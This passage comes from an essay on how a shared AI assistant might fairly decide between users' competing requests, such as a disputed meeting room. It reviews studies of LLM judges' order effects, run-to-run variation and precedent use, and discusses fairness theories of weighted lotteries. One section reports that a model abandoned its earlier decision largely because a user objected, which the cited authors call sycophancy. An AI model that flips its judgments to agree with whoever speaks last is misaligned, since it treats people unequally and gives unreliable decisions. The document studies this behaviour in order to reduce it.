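Posner and Saran doubt that formalism made GPT-4o the better judge. Its decisions resembled the students', and few people would replace experienced judges with students. Judges who bend a rule may also be preventing a bad result. When an assistant decides who gets a meeting room, ignoring sympathy is mostly an advantage, because Ben shouldn't lose the room for being less likable than Ana. It would be a disadvantage in an emergency such as an office flood, when following the usual rule could lead to a bad result.

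In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary dispute. A passenger has suffered \$750,000 of harm, such as pain and disfigurement, in an accident in her friend's car, which the friend was driving. Kansas law caps damages for such harm at \$250,000, Nebraska law has no cap, and each side argues for the law that favors it. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state most closely connected to the case, which the experiment takes to be the state where both people live.

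GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges had done so 52% of the time. Sympathy did not sway GPT-5 or the judges. The judges may sometimes have departed from the correct answer deliberately, since they seemed reluctant to apply the cap, and South Dakota's looser standard arguably gave them room to avoid it. GPT-5's score is still informative because it could not have reached 100% by always choosing the same state. The correct state switched between Kansas and Nebraska depending on the locations of the court and the accident.

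### Stores of past cases

Other systems store many past decisions and look up the relevant ones. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares these stores with legal precedent and notes that a precedent can guide later decisions through the rule in its holding and through its facts, which give an example of the rule being applied. Most of the stores researchers have tested rely on examples.

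*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a store of past decisions on two tasks, moderating Reddit comments and rating how toxic posts are. Software finds the 15 most similar past cases, the model marks which of them are relevant, and the most common outcome among those becomes the decision. The paper compared this method with giving the model, a version of GPT-4, written guidelines. In four of five groups, using past cases matched the group's own decisions significantly more often than using guidelines, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points.

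Chen and Zhang also had people choose the relevant cases. In the same four groups, the most common outcome among the chosen cases was more accurate than decisions made from guidelines. But when those people gave their own verdicts after reading the cases, they did no better than with guidelines. In the fifth group, only their own verdicts improved. So precedents mostly helped only when they determined the decision. Chen and Zhang could not compare the two approaches in the model because the full set of cases didn't fit into its input. Current models accept far longer inputs, so someone could now run that test.

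Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, remove the model from the final step. Their system, built at the social media company Xiaohongshu, retrieves 16 cases from a library of 40,000 for each post. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its own label, and the majority label is used. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer. The library also stores the reasons for past decisions, but only so that people can audit them. When the policy changes, staff relabel the cases and do not change the models.

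This design removes one source of run-to-run variation, because counting the same votes always gives the same result. It would work badly for the meeting room, because sixteen past decisions in favor of people with deadlines would outweigh the claim of a wheelchair user whose access need nobody had raised before. The recorded reasons could show that her case is different, but they don't count in the vote. The part most worth borrowing is sending unfamiliar cases to a person.

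A store of past decisions can also hold rules drawn from them. *CyberJurors* (2026) describes a system for disputes between online buyers and sellers, in which a model condenses the decisions and reasons of 17 human jurors into a general guideline for later cases. Its developers say that this makes the standards behind the verdicts more consistent.

### Does memory make decisions more consistent?

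Showing a model past decisions can make its decisions more uniform without making them better. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two systems that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. They added five similar past decisions while keeping the possible answers fixed. Jev generally became better at identifying the broken rule and at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Laya often flagged more or fewer posts without telling them apart any better. A shared assistant that changed as Laya did might approve more taxi claims after reading its old approvals, but be no better at spotting the valid ones.

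Past decisions about unrelated items can also affect a model's next judgment. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge computer code, forum comments and meals after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts on other items in the same conversation. The earlier verdicts shifted the next one toward the more common answer by about five percentage points on average. The shift was about twice as large on items the models were unsure of, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item.

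An assistant can follow that advice and still remember precedents. It can open a new conversation for each dispute and include only the records of similar disputes, so that a morning of rejected expense claims doesn't count against Ben's request for the room.

None of these experiments had a model decide a dispute between two users and then decide the same dispute again a week later. The closest evidence comes from the hot-water request, which DeepSeek approved three times out of six with no past cases. In each of the four conditions with past cases, it approved the request either every time or never. The past cases made it consistent, but whether it approved depended on the labels and on which cases it was shown.

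### Copying an outcome or following its reasons

An assistant keeps to the same rule by following the reason for last week's decision, since copying the outcome only keeps the winner the same. Copying can go wrong even when the earlier decision was right. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, found that small models can reuse a correct decision for a similar item whose status differs.

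*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) measures whether two models reach the same decision and, separately, whether they cite the same parts of a policy. The models cited similar rules when they agreed and very different ones when they disagreed. But GPT-4o's explanations showed that a cited rule may not have produced the decision.

| Study | Copying or following reasons? |
|---|---|
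| Yao and colleagues | Copying, in the label swaps; the records contained no reasons to follow |
| Temkit | Copying, from unrelated items |
| Tian and colleagues | Copying, from a similar item |
| Chen and Zhang | Copying by design, once the model has chosen the relevant cases |
| Lu and colleagues | Copying by design |
| Mazzoni and Failla | Mainly whether answers match recorded outcomes, though some tests require naming the broken rule |
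| Posner and Saran, war crimes appeal | Both at once, because whole judgments were swapped |
| Posner and Saran, car accident | Following a legal rule |
| *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* | Agreement on outcomes and on cited rules, measured separately |

A team could test its own assistant for this by changing only the recorded reason. Suppose Ana got a room that Ben also wanted. Ana had a deadline and an earlier booking, and Ben had the larger group. One version of the record gives Ana's deadline as the sufficient reason, and the other gives her booking. Carla, who has a deadline but no booking, then competes with Dev, who has the larger group. Under the reason model, the assistant must choose Carla if it is shown the first record, but may choose either person if it is shown the second. The team can run Carla and Dev's case many times with each record and compare how often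 Carla wins. If the two rates are the same, the recorded reason makes no difference, whatever the assistant writes in its explanation.

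## Does the order of the requests decide who wins?

The test with Carla and Dev also needs to control for the order of their requests. If Carla's request comes first in every prompt, she may win because of its position, regardless of what is in the record. This would be an order effect, a change in the decision caused only by which request or argument comes first.

The order in which people asked is different from the order in which their requests appear in the prompt. If a team has agreed that the earlier booking wins, the time of Ana's request is a valid reason to consider. The assistant can state it as a fact ("Ana asked on Monday, Ben on Tuesday"), which stays true even if Ben's request appears first in the prompt. An order effect comes from the layout of the prompt, where one request has to come first even if Ana and Ben asked at the same moment.

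### Repeatable and still arbitrary

Du measured run-to-run variation by sending the same prompt twice. The flip rate is the share of cases in which swapping the order changes who wins. A model can score very well on one measure and very badly on the other.

Suppose an assistant always grants the request it reads first. Someone who asks it about the room a hundred times, always with Ana's request first, will see Ana win every time and may conclude that the assistant is reliable. Putting Ben's request first would make Ben win every time instead.

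| Assistant | Same text twice, different winner | Order swapped, different winner |
|---|---|---|
| Grants whichever request comes first | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% |
| Gives the room to the only person with a deadline | 0% | 0% |

If the software lists users alphabetically, Ana's request always comes before Ben's, so with the first assistant she would win every week, although nobody decided to favor her. The coin is less repeatable than that assistant but fairer to Ben, because it gives him an even chance.

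### Fifteen appeals with the parties swapped

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested the effect of order on legal questions with no obvious answer. They used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The American cases came from a collection by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations judged who should win, several of them the same model with more or less reasoning switched on.

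Suttle and Lillis took every trial in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1 and ran it again with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. These two advocates were the most unequal pair, so one argument was often better than the other. Even so, the reversal changed the result in 11.2% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest judge, and in 57.8% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

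Some judges leaned toward one position. Mistral Small 3.2 chose the first party only 35% of the time, and Qwen3-8B with thinking on chose it 58% of the time. Suttle and Lillis name three configurations that favored the first party and five that favored the second. One of the three is a Gemini model, but in their table it chose the first party 51% of the time, which is not distinguishable from an even split, so it is safer to count only two configurations as favoring the first party.

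A preference for the first or second position does not explain all the reversals. GPT-5-nano also chose the first party 51% of the time, yet it reversed more than half of its results. Either it favored the first party in some trials and the second in others, or it was close to guessing.

### How many flips would happen anyway?

A judge that varies from run to run will sometimes change its answer after a swap even if order has no influence on it. If it gives its usual answer with probability $u$, two runs disagree when one gives the usual answer and the other doesn't, which happens with probability

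$$2u(1-u)$$

A judge that gives its usual answer 97% of the time will give two different answers in about 6% of pairs. If it gives its usual answer 92% of the time, that rises to about 15%.

Suttle and Lillis measured how often each judge gave its usual answer when it saw the facts of a case without any arguments. They concluded that, in almost every configuration, swapping the order changed results substantially more than this variation could. The comparison is easy to get wrong because a judge that gives its usual answer 92% of the time gives its unusual answer 8% of the time, but two of its answers differ almost twice as often. The table compares the flip rates with the rate calculated for chance alone.

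| Judge | Usual answer | Flips expected by chance | Flips observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 97% | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 92% | 14.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 89% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88% | 21.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 40.3% | 57.8% |

Five of the 20 configurations, including both versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less often than expected by chance, so their flips may be just ordinary variation. Claude Sonnet's flips are probably more than that, even though it was the most consistent judge when it saw no arguments.

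This check is rough because a judge may be more or less consistent once it has arguments to read. The formula also gives only an upper limit when one average covers many cases. For example, a judge that is certain in half of the cases and at 84% in the rest averages 92%, but it disagrees with itself in 13.4% of pairs rather than the 14.7% the formula gives.

A cleaner method is to run each order twice. Let $p$ be the chance that Ana wins when her request comes first, and $q$ the chance that she wins when it comes second. One run in each order gives different winners with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, depending on whose request is first. Subtracting the average of those two from the flip rate leaves

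$$(p-q)^2$$

If swapped runs disagree more often than repeated ones, the difference between the two disagreement rates is the square of the order effect. Because the effect is squared, an effect in Ana's favor in one case can't cancel an effect in Ben's favor in another.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected both numbers in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Their LLM judges compared pairs of summaries of *Guardian* science articles and had to pick a winner. The summaries, all cut to about the same length, came before the article in the prompt. For 50 of the articles, each judge made the full set of comparisons three times.

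| Judge | Same order, different winner | Order swapped, different winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

GPT-4o-mini comes close to the imaginary assistant that is repeatable and arbitrary. It is almost perfectly consistent when asked the same question twice, but swapping the order of the requests changed the winner in nearly half of the pairs. The formula gives a typical gap between $p$ and $q$ of about 67 percentage points, compared with a little under 30 for GPT-OSS-120b. More than half of GPT-OSS-120b's flips would have happened without any swap. These are older models doing an unusually close comparison, so the figures are poor guides to how often a current assistant would flip in a dispute over a meeting room, but they do show that repeatability and the effect of order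 need to be measured separately.

### One message or two

Whether the first request has an advantage depends on how the software delivers the text. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models, most with thinking both on and off, on tasks with mutually exclusive instructions. One instruction might ask for every field name in camelCase and another for snake_case, so a program can check which one the model followed.

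In one experiment, the user's instruction conflicted with a note that the assistant had supposedly saved in an earlier session. The instruction and the note appeared in both orders, either in one message or in separate messages. The table shows the share of replies that followed whichever came first, counting only replies that followed one of the two.

| Model | One message | Separate messages |
|---|---|---|
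| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 84.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, thinking on | 79.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, thinking off | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, thinking on | 84.5% | 36.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.1% | 53.2% |

Across the models and modes, the first line won 72% to 95% of the time when both lines were in one message and 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. For many of them, splitting the message gave the second line the advantage. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line placed after the task may read as a correction to it. That reading doesn't suit requests from two different people, and neither does the Model Spec's rule that a later message replaces an earlier one.

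The experiment had one user and a memory note, so applying it to two users is an inference. If it carries over, a product that joins Ana's and Ben's lines into one message would favor whoever it lists first, and one that sends them separately might favor whoever wrote last. Neither user could tell which way their product worked. A saved note about last week's decision is the same kind of text as the experiment's memory note, so whether it overrides Ben's new request might also depend on where the developer inserts it.

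Zarei and colleagues found a similar dependence on layout. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the position next to the article. So a team that tests its assistant with one prompt template can't assume the result holds for another. By analogy, moving the expenses policy from the top of the prompt to the bottom might change who wins a dispute about it.

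### Effects that cancel out

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) appear to show that order hardly matters. They gave five small and mid-sized models a system prompt that assigned two opposed roles with equal authority, such as a buyer who wants a low price and a seller who wants a high one. The prompt did not specify which role should prevail. They tested eight such pairs, each with 20 ordinary tasks. Another model scored each answer from −2 (fully favoring the first role in the pair) to +2 (fully favoring the other).

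Among answers that leaned either way, 52.5% favored the role that came first in the prompt. Swapping the order moved the average score by only about 0.1. But the average conceals shifts in opposite directions:

| Pair of roles (−2 / +2) | Score with the −2 role first | Score with the +2 role first | Which position gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer / seller | −0.99 | −0.17 | First |
| Risk-taker / risk-avoider | −0.55 | +0.09 | First |
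| Conservative / progressive | +0.34 | +0.02 | Second |
| Deontologist / utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.55 | Second |

The models sided strongly with the buyer when the buyer came first, but only slightly with the buyer when the seller came first. On political questions, each outlook did better when it came second. A developer who looked only at the average over all eight pairs would decide that order was harmless, but it would be a serious problem for a team that used the assistant mainly for negotiations.

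This also limits a common way of correcting for order. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judge models, with every comparison in both orders, and gave each judge a single number $b$ for its preference between positions. In terms of Ana and Ben, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Ana wins})}{P(\text{Ben wins})} = s_{\text{Ana}} - s_{\text{Ben}} + a\,b$$

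where the $s$ terms measure how strong the judge finds each request, and $a$ is $+1$ if Ana's comes first and $-1$ if Ben's does. Suppose $b$ is 0.5. If the requests are equally strong, Ana wins 62% of the time from the first position and 38% from the second. If hers is much stronger, with a difference of 3, she wins 97% or 92% of the time. The formula makes clear why an order effect does most of its damage in close cases. But it assumes that a judge's preference between positions stays the same from case to case, and the results for buyers and conservatives suggest that for some models it doesn't.

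In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the wording around the two roles mattered more than their order. The researchers sorted answers into those that sided with one role, compromised, answered for each role in turn, or refused. Some prompts said the model was "both" roles, some described the two roles separately, and some merged the descriptions without naming either role. On average, about 28% of answers would have to change type to turn the mix under one of these framings into the mix under another. Swapping the order changed the mix by 4%, and small changes to the word "both" changed it by 3%. Separate descriptions led to more answers that dealt with each role in turn, and merged descriptions led to more answers that took a side. For a shared assistant, this suggests keeping "Ana asks for..." and "Ben asks for..." separate in the prompt. A summary such as "the team wants the room for a client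 call and a workshop" makes it easier for the model to pick one request and ignore the other person's.

### Human judges

People may have the same weakness. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story, where one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The side that spoke first won 63% of the time when it accused the culprit and 59% of the time when it accused the innocent suspect.

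The evidence for an order effect is weaker for the human readers than for the models, because there were only four stories and each had a fixed speaking order. The side accusing the culprit went first in two of them, and those two may have been easier to solve. Each person also read only one debate, and anyone asked to judge it again would remember the first reading. An assistant can read Ana's and Ben's requests in both orders with no memory of the first reading, which gives it an advantage over a human manager if its developer sets it up that way.

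### Why the same text gets different answers

A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. It scores every possible next token and usually picks among the likely ones at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict. This share was 2.9% on about half of the 29 questions and 23.6% on the rest. Yagubyan calls it a flip rate, but it isn't the flip rate defined here. It may also include order effects, because the order was random from run to run.

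Setting the temperature to zero reduced the share to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining share is surprising because a model that always takes the top token should repeat itself exactly. Yagubyan thinks the likely causes are rounding and how servers batch requests, though the study did not test this.

Rounding can matter because computers store most decimals inexactly, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may do the additions in a different order when it groups a user's request with different requests. The difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied for the top score. It can then change one word, and everything the model writes afterward builds on that word.

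Models that reason before answering have another source of variation. Zarei and colleagues note that GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting and that GPT-OSS-120b picks tokens at random while it reasons. The verdicts of these two models changed on 11% to 15% of repeats, compared with 2% to 4% for the judges that don't reason. So a newer model that reasons more about each request may well be less consistent, and its developer may be unable to turn the variation off.

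Taking a majority vote over several runs helps. In Yagubyan's data, three runs were enough to match the 50-run majority 90% of the time, and 11 runs were enough for 95%. On the unstable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. But if every run presents the requests in the same order, a vote can't correct an order effect. An assistant that always grants the first request would give Ana the room in all 50 runs if her request came first in each.

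### Running both orders

The remedy is to ask the question in both orders. For Ana and Ben, it works like this:

1. Open a new conversation, put Ana's request first, and ask who should get the room and why.
2. Open another new conversation with the same text, except that Ben's request comes first.
3. If the same person wins both times, grant that person's request.
4. If the winner changes, treat the clash as a tie.

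Each order has to be tested in a separate conversation because a model's earlier verdicts influence its later ones, as Temkit found. Only the order in which the requests appear should change, while everything else stays the same, including the names, the policy and any facts about who asked when.

In the notation above, Ana wins the test with probability $pq$ and Ben with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, so neither gains from a model's bias toward one position. An assistant that always grants the first request now always produces a tie, which is correct because its choice never depended on who made the request.

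A coin-tossing assistant is harder to catch. Its two answers agree half the time by luck, and the test then reports a clear winner. More runs would expose it. With four runs in each order, a fair coin produces the same winner eight times out of eight in only

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 0.8\%$$

of cases. A team could use two runs for everyday clashes and eight for a decision that will become a precedent. The extra runs are worthwhile there, because if the assistant records a win that Ana owed to her place in the prompt, every later case that follows the record repeats the accident. When the test ends in a tie, the record should say so, and not invent a reason for whichever outcome the tie-break produced. How to break the tie is a question about fairness, and more runs of the model can't answer it.

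Another limit of the test is that it detects only dependence on order. The care-home robot that serves residents alphabetically would pass, and so would an assistant that always sides with the user who has the more senior job title. Cai and colleagues note that judge models can still differ systematically from people after a correction for order. Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts for comparison, so their results measure only consistency.

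Three users with incompatible requests can appear in six orders, and four users in 24. Deciding the requests two at a time is unreliable, because Laddha and colleagues show that two models can pick the same winner in every pair and still pick different winners when three instructions conflict. An assistant could instead run three orders, so that each person comes first, second and third once, and grant a request only if it wins in all three.

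The test also requires both requests to be pending at the same time. If Ana asks on Monday and the assistant books the room immediately, somebody may already have relied on that booking by the time Ben asks on Tuesday. The team could have the assistant collect requests until a fixed time, which would make Ana wait, or it could openly adopt first come, first served.

### Letting the assistant answer "equal"

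Zarei and colleagues found that letting a model answer that two requests are equally good, on its own, raised the rate of disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. They counted a disagreement whenever the two orders gave different verdicts, including "equal" in one order and a winner in the other. The option might be expected to help, because a model forced to choose between equally good requests may use position as a tiebreaker.

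For example, when the article came first and GPT-5-mini had to choose a winner, swapping the requests changed its choice in 27.1% of pairs. When it could also answer "equal", the winner changed in only 12.8%, but in another 26.4% it answered "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the "equal" option for just one of 1,200 pairs, yet the share of pairs where its winner changed rose from 53.2% to 69.8% in the same layout, apparently because mentioning a tie in the prompt made it favor the first position more.

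Combining the "equal" option with a step called reflection worked better. The judge first assessed each summary on its own in writing, without naming a winner. Given both assessments, it then compared the summaries on four separate criteria, such as factual accuracy and how much important information each kept. The assessments were identical in both orders because the judge wrote them before either comparison. Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower in all eight settings than when the judge used the same criteria without reflection or an "equal" option.

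The improvement came largely from ties. The judges called the summaries equal in both orders for 51% to 67% of the comparisons and picked the same winner twice for only 9% to 29%. A tie may be the correct verdict for summaries of matched length. GPT-4o-mini was still unreliable. When it named a winner in both orders, it chose by position about half the time.

A shared assistant could adapt this by writing a short note on Ana's need for the room and another on Ben's, each in a conversation that doesn't mention the other person, and then comparing the notes in both orders. If it answers "equal" in one order and "Ana" in the other, it would be safer to call it a tie, since Ana came out ahead in only one order. The team should expect many ties and agree beforehand on how to handle them.

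### Telling people that there was a conflict

None of these checks helps Ben if he never learns that his request was competing with another. Models seldom mention this unless asked. When Lee and colleagues asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, 96% of answers mentioned the conflict in some form. When the same models had an ordinary task to do, half of the answers never mentioned it, and only 7% said that both roles could not be satisfied. In 2% of answers, the model declined to answer or asked which role to follow.

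Even an answer that looks like a compromise may favor one side. Of the answers that blended the two roles, 35% leaned toward one of them, and when the roles were buyer and seller, 62% leaned toward the buyer. Disclosure was even rarer in the study by Laddha and colleagues, where at most 2.9% of replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the conflict. Much of the difference is probably because Laddha and colleagues searched for fixed keywords in replies to short technical tasks, while Lee and colleagues had a model look for any mention of tension.

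Since models recognize a conflict when someone asks about it, the developer can make checking for one a separate step. Before deciding anything, the assistant checks whether it can grant all the pending requests. If it can't, it tells each person what the other asked for, and either who won and why or that the case was a tie. This gives Ben a chance to object, though the decision is still just as arbitrary.

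His objection then creates its own order effect, because he speaks last. Suttle and Lillis had models decide a case from the facts alone, then gave them an argument for the other side, either with or without the model's original decision included in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger thinking budget, abandoned its original answer in 55% of trials when the decision was included and 11% when it wasn't. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning switched less often when the decision was included (11%) than when it wasn't (17%). Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behavior to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is talking, and say that presenting both sides at once largely removes it.

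An assistant that argued with Ben in the same conversation might therefore give him the room just because he complained, then give it back to Ana when she complained. It should instead add any new fact from his complaint to the description of the dispute, ask Ana for her reply, and judge the dispute again from the start with the requests in both orders.

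## When is drawing lots the fair way to decide?

If the assistant picks a different winner when the order of the requests is swapped, the requests count as tied, and a coin toss is the obvious way to break the tie. The philosopher John Broome thinks drawing lots can be the fairest method even when one person's case is slightly better than the other's.

### What people are owed

Suppose the room would do Ana and Ben equal good. Tossing a coin for it seems fairer to many people than giving it to Ana outright, but the two options are equally good if only the total benefit matters, as utilitarians hold. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), Broome argues that a utilitarian approach is inadequate here. He developed his own answer in *Fairness* (1990), which Piller quotes at length and defends in *Treating Broome Fairly* (2017).

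Broome divides the reasons for giving someone a good into claims, which are duties owed to that person, and other reasons, such as the benefit to everyone else. Claims can come from a need, a right or a debt of gratitude, among other sources.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, quotes an example that separates claims from other reasons to favor someone. Somebody has to go on a mission that will probably be fatal. One candidate has talents that make the mission more likely to succeed, but don't make her more likely to survive. Sending her is best for everyone else, but her claim to stay behind is as strong as theirs, so it seems unfair not to draw lots. By the same distinction, a deadline plausibly gives Ana a claim to the room, because the team owes its members the means to do their jobs. If her client also pays more than Ben's, the team has another reason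 to favor her, but it doesn't owe her the room for that reason.

Broome takes fairness to mean satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Fairness in this sense only compares how people's claims are treated, so if Ana and Ben have equal claims to the room, leaving it empty would be perfectly fair to both. But it would also waste the room. Broome accounts for this with a separate requirement that claims should be satisfied, which can outweigh fairness. If each of them needs only two hours, the assistant can split the afternoon and meet both requirements.

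When Ana and Ben each need the room for the whole afternoon, one of them has to lose, so no option is completely fair. A coin toss gives them an equal chance, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", but only one gets the room. Giving Ana the room outright makes both their chances and the outcome unequal.

He extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims call for equal chances, he finds it implausible that someone whose claim is only very slightly weaker should have no chance at all. He proposes a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims get better odds.

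Even a fair draw may be the wrong choice. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a rescuer who can save either one person or five others. He argues that a coin toss is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing, because the greater good overrides fairness.

### Ten Thursdays at 60 to 40

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the room every Thursday for ten weeks, and the team judges the strength of their claims as 60 to 40 in Ana's favor. In a weighted lottery, Ben's chance each week is his share of the total:

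$$\frac{40}{60 + 40} = 0.4$$

He can expect $10 \times 0.4 = 4$ turns, and his chance of getting none is $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$.

| Method | Turns Ben can expect | Chance that Ben gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger claim always wins | 0 | 100% |
| Weighted lottery, 60 to 40 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Fair coin | 5 | 0.1% |

Drawing lots can give Ben many more or fewer turns than the expected four. He has about a 5% chance of getting one turn or none, and a 17% chance of getting six or more, which would leave Ana with at most four despite her stronger claim. Taking turns in a fixed order would avoid this.

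The lottery also produces less total benefit on average. If each afternoon is worth 6 to Ana and 4 to Ben, always choosing Ana produces 60 over the ten weeks, while the lottery produces an average of 52. Broome's theory can justify the lottery only if fairness to Ben outweighs that loss.

### Lotteries for decisions made by machines

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Position*, apply Broome's theory to algorithms that allocate jobs, medical treatment and other scarce goods. These algorithms usually score everyone and give the good to the highest scorers. Jain and colleagues object that this denies everyone else's claims even a chance of being satisfied.

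They also worry about the same people losing everywhere. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools, so a candidate whom the software underrates may be turned away by many employers. Losses can also build on one another, because a person who gets an early opportunity often has a stronger claim to the next. Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman had earlier argued, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), that arbitrary decisions, which are not normally a moral concern in themselves, become one when the same algorithm, or several based on the same data, can exclude someone from many opportunities.

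The remaining argument for drawing lots is that a score only estimates the strength of someone's claim, and a fixed cut-off repeats the score's errors for the same people.

When there are several winners, Jain and colleagues draw them one at a time and recalculate the odds after each draw. Suppose three people with claims of 50, 30 and 20 compete for two rooms. If the person with 50 wins the first draw, the person with 30 has a 60% chance of getting the second room and the person with 20 has a 40% chance.

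One proposal is a partial lottery, which draws lots only when the claims are not clearly strong or weak. With eight places, for example, the four strongest claimants could get places outright and the next eight could draw for the other four. In one simulation, a partial lottery cut the expected benefit by 2% but reduced the share of people who were turned down by every decision-maker by more than 20%, provided there were more than two decision-makers.

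Researchers used Swiss unemployment records to study a hypothetical job support program with places for a quarter of the people. The program was meant for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest risk scores was right about 63% of the time, and drawing lots for half of the places among people near the cut-off lowered that success rate by only 0.8%.

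Another kind of lottery bases the odds on disagreement between models. Jain and colleagues retrained a model 11 times on random halves of the data. Anyone whom all 11 models ranked high enough got a place, and the rest entered a lottery weighted by how many models had chosen them. A shared assistant could similarly judge Ana's and Ben's requests ten times, five in each order. If it chose Ana seven times, she would get a 70% chance in the draw.

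But the share of runs measures how sure the model is that Ana's claim is stronger, not how much stronger it is. It could be certain of a tiny difference. Uncertainty about the ranking is also not a reason to draw lots if accuracy is all that matters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ana has the stronger claim. Choosing her is right 60% of the time, but a 60 to 40 draw picks the stronger claimant only

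$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$$

of the time. Jain and colleagues suggest that the apparent loss from randomizing may be an illusion when scores are uncertain. That can be true if the scores are badly wrong, but if they are even roughly reliable, the case for a lottery has to rest on fairness.

### Is a cut-off ever fair?

Vredenburgh uses the argument to criticize decision thresholds, the cut-offs that convert a score into a yes or no. If a lender requires a credit score of 620, it may turn away someone at 619 who is just as creditworthy as someone it accepts at 621. She thinks the problem goes beyond near misses, because a cut-off is unfair if it denies any chance to someone with a claim or gives people chances out of proportion to their claims. It avoids both problems only when everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none.

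She thinks a creditworthy person's claim to a loan is against the banks as a group, not any particular bank, so it is unmet only if they all refuse. Ben's claim is similar, since the team owes him a usable room on some reasonable number of days, but not on this particular Thursday. A rule that gives Ana the room whenever her claim is slightly stronger could leave him with no days at all.

Vredenburgh acknowledges that most philosophers who write about lotteries reject weighted ones. They think the strongest claim should win and lots should only break ties. George Sher treats this as part of what "strongest claim" means. Others argue that reasons can't guide action unless people can add them up and act on the balance.

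Her reply combines two ideas about fairness. The first is that people are equals, so each should have a real chance to pursue the life they want, and they lose that chance when many institutions share data and apply the same arbitrary criterion. The second is that people rely on the criteria institutions announce, so someone who has worked to meet them can legitimately expect to benefit. A weighted lottery takes both ideas into account, because better qualifications improve a person's odds without shutting anyone out entirely. Under the tie-breaking view, by contrast, even a tiny advantage on a doubtful criterion decides the outcome.

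This is a good argument for jobs and loans, where one standardized score can follow a person for years. It is weaker for a single meeting room, especially if Ben can easily work elsewhere. It is stronger if the assistant also assigns the projector, the training budget and the vacation dates, and ranks Ana slightly higher each time. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, applies the same reasoning to choosing the principles that AI systems should follow when the people affected disagree about values and have claims of different strengths.

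Medical ethicists have made similar proposals. *Fair by chance* (2026) concludes that when an algorithm scores how likely patients are to respond to a scarce therapy, each patient's chance of receiving it should match their score, even though some of the best responders may then miss out. The public seems less keen on lots. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, a survey about which of two patients should get a ventilator, participants left the choice to chance in 20.3% of the pairs where they had that option. But 61.6% did so at least once, so most participants didn't reject lots altogether.

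### A chance is not a share

One defense of lotteries treats a chance of getting a good as a share of that good. If Ana and Ben can't each have half of the room, they can each have half of the probability of getting it. Piller rejects this defense, which critics often mistakenly attribute to Broome. Unlike splitting a cake, splitting the probability still leaves one person with the whole room.

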